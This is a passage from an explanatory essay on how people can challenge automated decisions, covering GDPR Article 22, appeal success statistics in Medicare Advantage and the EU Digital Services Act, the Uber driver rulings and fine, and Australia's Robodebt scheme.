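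What triggers the duty determines how easily a company can avoid it. If our lender has a loan officer review each file properly, its refusals fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and the British rules, even though the officer will see the same wrong income as the software. A lender can't avoid the American notice this way, because the refusal alone triggers it. The notice also reaches people who would never think of asking for reasons, whereas CK had to know she could demand an explanation and then fight for it.

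The GDPR gives this applicant the most useful disclosure, because it lets them obtain the €1,900 figure itself and an account of how the lender used it. The American notice would at least direct their attention to income. In Colorado, the result could depend on the final rules, because a letter that mentions only "financial information" would not help.

The weakest point of the right to challenge a decision is that, when a company made the decision, the first reviewer usually works for that company. Article 22(3) of the GDPR doesn't require the reviewer to be independent or limit how long the review may take. Under official GDPR guidelines, however, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts and regulators are independent, but few people will go to court over a small matter such as a phone contract.

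None of the regimes for private companies guarantees the applicant the loan, even after a correction. The lender must correct the income figure and, in the EU, reconsider the refusal, but it can decide whom to lend to, within limits such as the ban on discrimination. The applicant's best argument still rests on the lender's own threshold of 0.20.

Low-value decisions mostly fall outside these rights. A shop's refusal to refund a broken kettle is unlikely to count as a significant effect under the GDPR, and Annex III does not list systems that decide refunds. But the customer may not need an explanation, because EU consumer law lets a buyer demand a repair or replacement from the seller if the goods were faulty when delivered, regardless of why the shop's agent refused the refund.

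## How challenges are heard and how often they succeed

Many challenges fail before anyone considers whether they are right. To challenge the lender's refusal, the applicant who earns €2,400 has to learn that they can, get the file, submit the challenge, and find a reviewer who can change the result in time to help.

### From notice to remedy

To challenge a decision, people need to know that it has been made, who made it and how to object. Uber told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that its decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of a case against the company by the law firm BDK Advokati, so those drivers had nothing specific to deny. Other people never get a notice, for example because software ranked their job application 300th and no recruiter opened it.

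Applicants also need the record early enough to use it. If the lender allows 30 days for an appeal but takes a month to answer a request for the record, as the GDPR permits, the applicant may have to appeal before seeing the €1,900. The lender could avoid this by enclosing the record with the refusal, or by counting the 30 days from when the applicant receives the record.

Filing a challenge can be hard work. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) says the channel for appeals should be clear, accessible, affordable and efficient. It warns that appeals can shift the burden of fixing a system onto the people it harms, and suggests letting people talk to the decision-maker directly or through a representative.

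The reviewer then needs the power to reverse the decision, and has to look beyond the lender's file, which contains the wrong income.

A review can reach the right answer too late to help. A landlord won't hold a flat for three months while a credit agency looks into an applicant's score. Because an organisation can gain from delay, a deadline for the reviewer helps only if missing it has a consequence, such as letting the person go straight to court.

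It also matters who bears the loss while a challenge is pending. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because they might have nothing to live on while they waited. Suspended Uber drivers lose their income immediately. Uber may have good reason to act quickly when it suspects fraud, but that reason weakens as the suspension continues. The loan applicant has no existing loan to protect, so a fast review is the most they can ask for.

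A successful challenge needs a remedy. The lender should rerun its model with the correct income of €2,400 and replace the wrong figure wherever else it uses it. Otherwise, the applicant's next application will fail for the same reason. Alfrink and colleagues also include compensation for any harm caused in the meantime.

### Kaminski and Urban's four designs

Laws differ in how much of this process they prescribe. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classify rights to contest along two axes. The first is whether the law sets out the steps in detail (a contestation rule) or gives a general instruction and leaves the organisation to work out the steps (a contestation standard). The second is whether the law provides only a procedure or also a substantive right, which determines what the challenger should get if they are correct.

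| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| General standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

The Fair Credit Billing Act gives a cardholder 60 days to report a mistake on a credit card bill. The card issuer must acknowledge the report within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. It may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and it must correct the bill if there was a mistake.

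The copyright system sets out its steps just as precisely. A platform removes a video when a copyright holder complains, and restores it about two weeks later if the uploader objects and the copyright holder doesn't sue. But the platform never has to decide whether the video infringed anyone's copyright. Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine to remove links to information about them. The search engine has to weigh their privacy against the public's interest in that information, but it largely designs its own procedure.

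A billing-style rule would suit the loan applicant, because a legislature can define "you used the wrong income" in advance as a ground for a challenge. It would suit a customer with an unusual excuse for a late return much less. The GDPR's combination is the weakest for both of them, because it fixes neither the steps nor the outcome. But detailed rules also have problems. The copyright procedure is so mechanical that companies can use software to send enormous numbers of takedown notices, and many uploaders never object.

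### Features and practices that support a challenge

Alfrink and colleagues approach the problem as designers. They reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and collected five features of an AI system that help people contest it:

1. Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as a second automated system, run by someone else, that checks each decision and refers disagreements to a person.
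2. Interactive control, which lets staff, and sometimes decision subjects, correct a result or add information.
3. Explanations of the system's behaviour, including why the organisation thinks a decision is a good one.
4. A way to request human review and intervention.
5. Tools that let outsiders examine the whole system, such as documents on its data, its performance and how developers built it.

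They also list six practices for the organisation:

1. Safeguards set before development starts, including a decision on who can contest what.
2. "Agonistic" development, in which the people affected argue with developers about the choice of data and model.
3. Quality assurance during development.
4. Quality assurance after deployment, with appeals as one source of evidence about faults.
5. Risk mitigation, mainly by teaching people what the system can and can't do.
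6. Oversight by third parties, such as regulators and campaign groups.

In the loan case, interactive control could have let the applicant see the €1,900 figure and correct it before the lender decided. If appeals officers also reported each proven mistake to whoever maintains the income data, one set of payslips could help the lender find hundreds of other outdated figures.

The framework collects what researchers recommend, and Alfrink and colleagues call it preliminary. It doesn't show which of the 11 items make the most difference, or which three an organisation should choose if it can afford only three. They also report an argument that software can't handle challenges alone, because a challenge requires a real exchange of reasons. This argument is convincing when someone disputes the 0.20 limit, but less so when a number is wrong, since software could check the payslips and rerun the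 model in seconds, leaving a person to handle the cases where the applicant still objects.

### Whether reviewers disagree with the machine

Human review does little good if the reviewer always agrees with the software. In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right in the other cases, but staff also had little time and could expect their managers to question them if they disagreed with it.

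Other evidence is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a risk model show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information, including the call itself and the family's records.

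Reviewers may not defer to machines any more than to people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants the same advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from a human expert. In three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, they found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more. This casts doubt on a special bias towards machines, but people challenging a decision are still at a disadvantage if their reviewer tends to accept whatever advice arrives first.

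The Allegheny study suggests that the information available to a reviewer matters a great deal. Alfrink and colleagues likewise warn that a human at the end of the process may be no safeguard if they can't go beyond what the system told them. For example, an appeals officer who sees payslips can catch a mistake that an officer who sees only a score will miss.

Independent review may influence decisions before a case reaches the reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people, an insurer that upholds its own refusal must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*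 (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that large insurers in 2025 reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in marketplace plans. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may review their refusals more carefully when an outsider will check them. This explanation is plausible, but the figures can't prove it because the plans also differ in other ways.

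A reviewer's rate of agreement with the software doesn't show whether they are doing their job, since agreement is correct when the software is right. An organisation could check by adding a few unannounced test cases with known mistakes. If a lender's appeals officers uphold a refusal based on an obviously wrong income, for example, the lender will know that it has a problem, even if its other statistics look good.

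### The Uber drivers

The disputes between Uber and its drivers show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a human review is real. Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and said that its staff then investigated. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, two members of a specialised team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the decisions.

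EU Law Analysis (2021) traces that result to a rule of Dutch civil procedure. The court treats a factual statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its reviews. They would have struggled to do so, because only Uber knew what its reviewers did.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber said that a team in Krakow had investigated each fraud signal by hand, but the court had no examples or figures to show that the team contacted drivers after a warning and then decided whether to close their accounts permanently (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver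 before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

The ruling puts the burden on the company to show what the reviewers did, which is fair because the company can keep records of it. The interview is a less reliable sign, because the interviewer might still have had no power to depart from the software's result. But it does give the reviewer a chance to get information from the driver that the software didn't have.

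The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about how it had made the three decisions. But the drivers then had to enforce the appeal court's order. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had disobeyed it, and ordered the company to pay €584,000 to two of the drivers and a further €4,000 for each day that it still didn't comply (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*).

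A French human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority in 2020 on behalf of 171 other drivers. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, states that Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers and didn't tell them enough about those decisions. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices.

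According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent suspension. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions.

Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber disagrees and says it never automated permanent deactivations. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds that Uber considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost access over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026.

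### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare Advantage has some of the best figures on how often challenges succeed, because insurers must report them to the government. Patients often need their insurer's approval before a costly treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for approval that year, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

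Insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so nobody knows how many of these refusals were automated. The figures are evidence about how appeals work, but they can't be used to judge how accurate the AI is.

If a is the share of refusals that people appeal and o is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of all refusals that insurers reverse is

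a × o = 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3 per cent of their refusals, or roughly 380,000. About 91,000 more were upheld on appeal. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million, so those refusals were not reviewed.

To estimate how many refusals were wrong, one would also need u, the share of wrong refusals among those that nobody appealed. If reviewers always get appeals right, then

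share of wrong refusals = a × o + (1 − a) × u

The figures contain no information about u, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (u) | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 53.5% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

Insurers can argue that u is low because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, while patients' advocates can argue that it is high because sick people may give up even when they are right. The trend from 2019 to 2024 gives the advocates some support. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 per cent, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all the wrong refusals in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped. This is weak evidence,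 though, because the kinds of treatment that needed approval also changed over those years.

A reversal doesn't always mean the refusal was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In that case the insurer decided correctly on the information it had, but the patient still waited for treatment they needed.

A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, shows how easily people can mistake the success rate of appeals for the error rate of all decisions. The plaintiffs alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, had an error rate of 90 per cent. Their evidence was that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. But they also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those numbers,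 appeals reversed about 0.18 per cent of all refusals, and there is no way to tell how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions about coverage.

Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. People appealed only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, so Kaiser reversed 0.8 per cent of its refusals. This low rate could mean that Kaiser rarely refuses anyone wrongly, or that its patients rarely appeal. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals, so 1.8 per cent of refusals were reversed.

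For 2025, insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals, so nobody can work out a or a × o from these figures. KFF adds that an insurer reporting zero successful appeals needn't say whether it received any appeals. The 67 per cent reversal rate for 2025 covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win since 2024.

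It is not yet known whether u is closer to 10 per cent or 80. The government could estimate it by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Even 400 cases would put the estimate within about five percentage points of the true figure.

### Complaints about online platforms

People who use online platforms in the EU have two ways to challenge a decision without going to court. One is to complain to the platform under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient reason to. It may not decide complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process.

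Article 21 lets people take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It may charge the user at most a nominal fee, and the platform must pay the body's fees if the user wins.

The European Commission said in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. Independent bodies handle far fewer cases. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

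Few users take a dispute to an independent body, and those who do may have the strongest cases or the most patience, so the higher success rate doesn't prove that these bodies are more generous. The share of all decisions that platforms reverse is hard to calculate because the public database of statements of reasons covers a different set of services and dates, and because some complaints come from people who wanted a platform to remove something it left up.

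These totals mix decisions by software with decisions by staff. Platforms could publish separate reversal rates for automated and human decisions by linking each complaint to its statement of reasons, which records any use of automation. A much higher rate for automated decisions wouldn't show which kind was more accurate overall, because people might complain about automated ones more selectively, but it would give regulators a good reason to look into the difference.

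### What decision subjects say they want

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, whether the person affected could take part, and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate, and a quick result. They thought such a review would be more likely to go their way, but they also wanted someone to understand their situation and treat them with dignity.

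Yurrita and colleagues got a partly different result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a chance to contest it. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

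The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A person who listens to the applicant's objection offers something that a person supervising the software in the background doesn't. An organisation with a limited staff budget might therefore do better to have its staff answer appeals than approve every result.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several ways for users to appeal an account suspension. None made people see the decision as fairer than having no appeal at all. Many participants doubted that the platform would take an appeal seriously, and if they were right, a better-designed form wouldn't have helped them.

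All three studies measured opinions, mostly about imagined cases. People can be satisfied with a polite hearing that leaves a wrong decision in place, or dissatisfied with a correct decision. Their opinions help predict whether they will appeal, which affects a, but don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes.

Alfrink and colleagues, drawing on earlier research by Lyons and by Vaccaro, also recommend enabling people to act together. They suggest publicising individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment with others' and find those with the same problem. The loan applicant might learn that forty other people had been refused over income figures from the same old file.

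### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year. Between 2015 and 2019 it demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. If someone's averaged income was higher than the income they had reported, they had to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the department usually treated the average as their actual income and issued a debt.

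People who appealed often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a person's average income couldn't prove how much they had earned in a given fortnight, and so couldn't establish a debt. Other tribunal decisions followed the same reasoning. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, and the department didn't appeal them. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of those who won and went on averaging everyone else's income.

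This could continue even if every appeal succeeded. If 10 per cent of people appeal against an unlawful debt and all of them win, the department still collects from the other 90 per cent. The rule was unlawful in every case where the department relied on averaging alone, but a perfect success rate on appeal would have looked like evidence of a fair system.

The scheme ended only after lawyers challenged the rule itself in court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left no dispute for a judge to rule on. In Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. In 2021 the court approved the settlement of a group action, under which the government paid A$112 million in compensation, on top of about A$750 million in refunds and the cancellation of other debts. A royal commission, a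 public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The government can't end a group action by paying off a single claimant. Group actions also suit cases in which nobody can prove an individual loss. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber over its automated pay and ride allocation. One driver would struggle to show that a particular ride should have gone to them, but the pattern across thousands of drivers might reveal a great deal about how Uber allocates rides. However, group actions are expensive and slow. They need lawyers willing to risk years of work, and they may end in a settlement that leaves the legal question open.

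An audit can reach people who never complain, but an auditor who checks only whether software follows its rule will miss that the rule is unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for people who received them. The Ombudsman's report didn't determine whether averaging was lawful, although a government department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that it wasn't.

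Regulators can demand records that no individual would see and stop a practice for everyone. But the Uber fine came six years after the complaint, and none of the money goes to the drivers. If the fine is upheld on appeal, its size may deter other companies. A quick order to restore their accounts would have helped the 171 drivers more.

Australia could have stopped Robodebt sooner if the tribunal had published its first-level social security decisions that reached significant legal conclusions, as the royal commission later recommended. Carney's reasoning would then have been available to the next person who appealed. Publication wouldn't have helped people who never appealed, so an organisation that loses on a ground affecting other people should also have to appeal or apply the ruling to all of them. Applying a ruling to everyone is much easier with automated systems than it was with paper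 files, because a department that has kept proper records can search them for everyone whose income it averaged.
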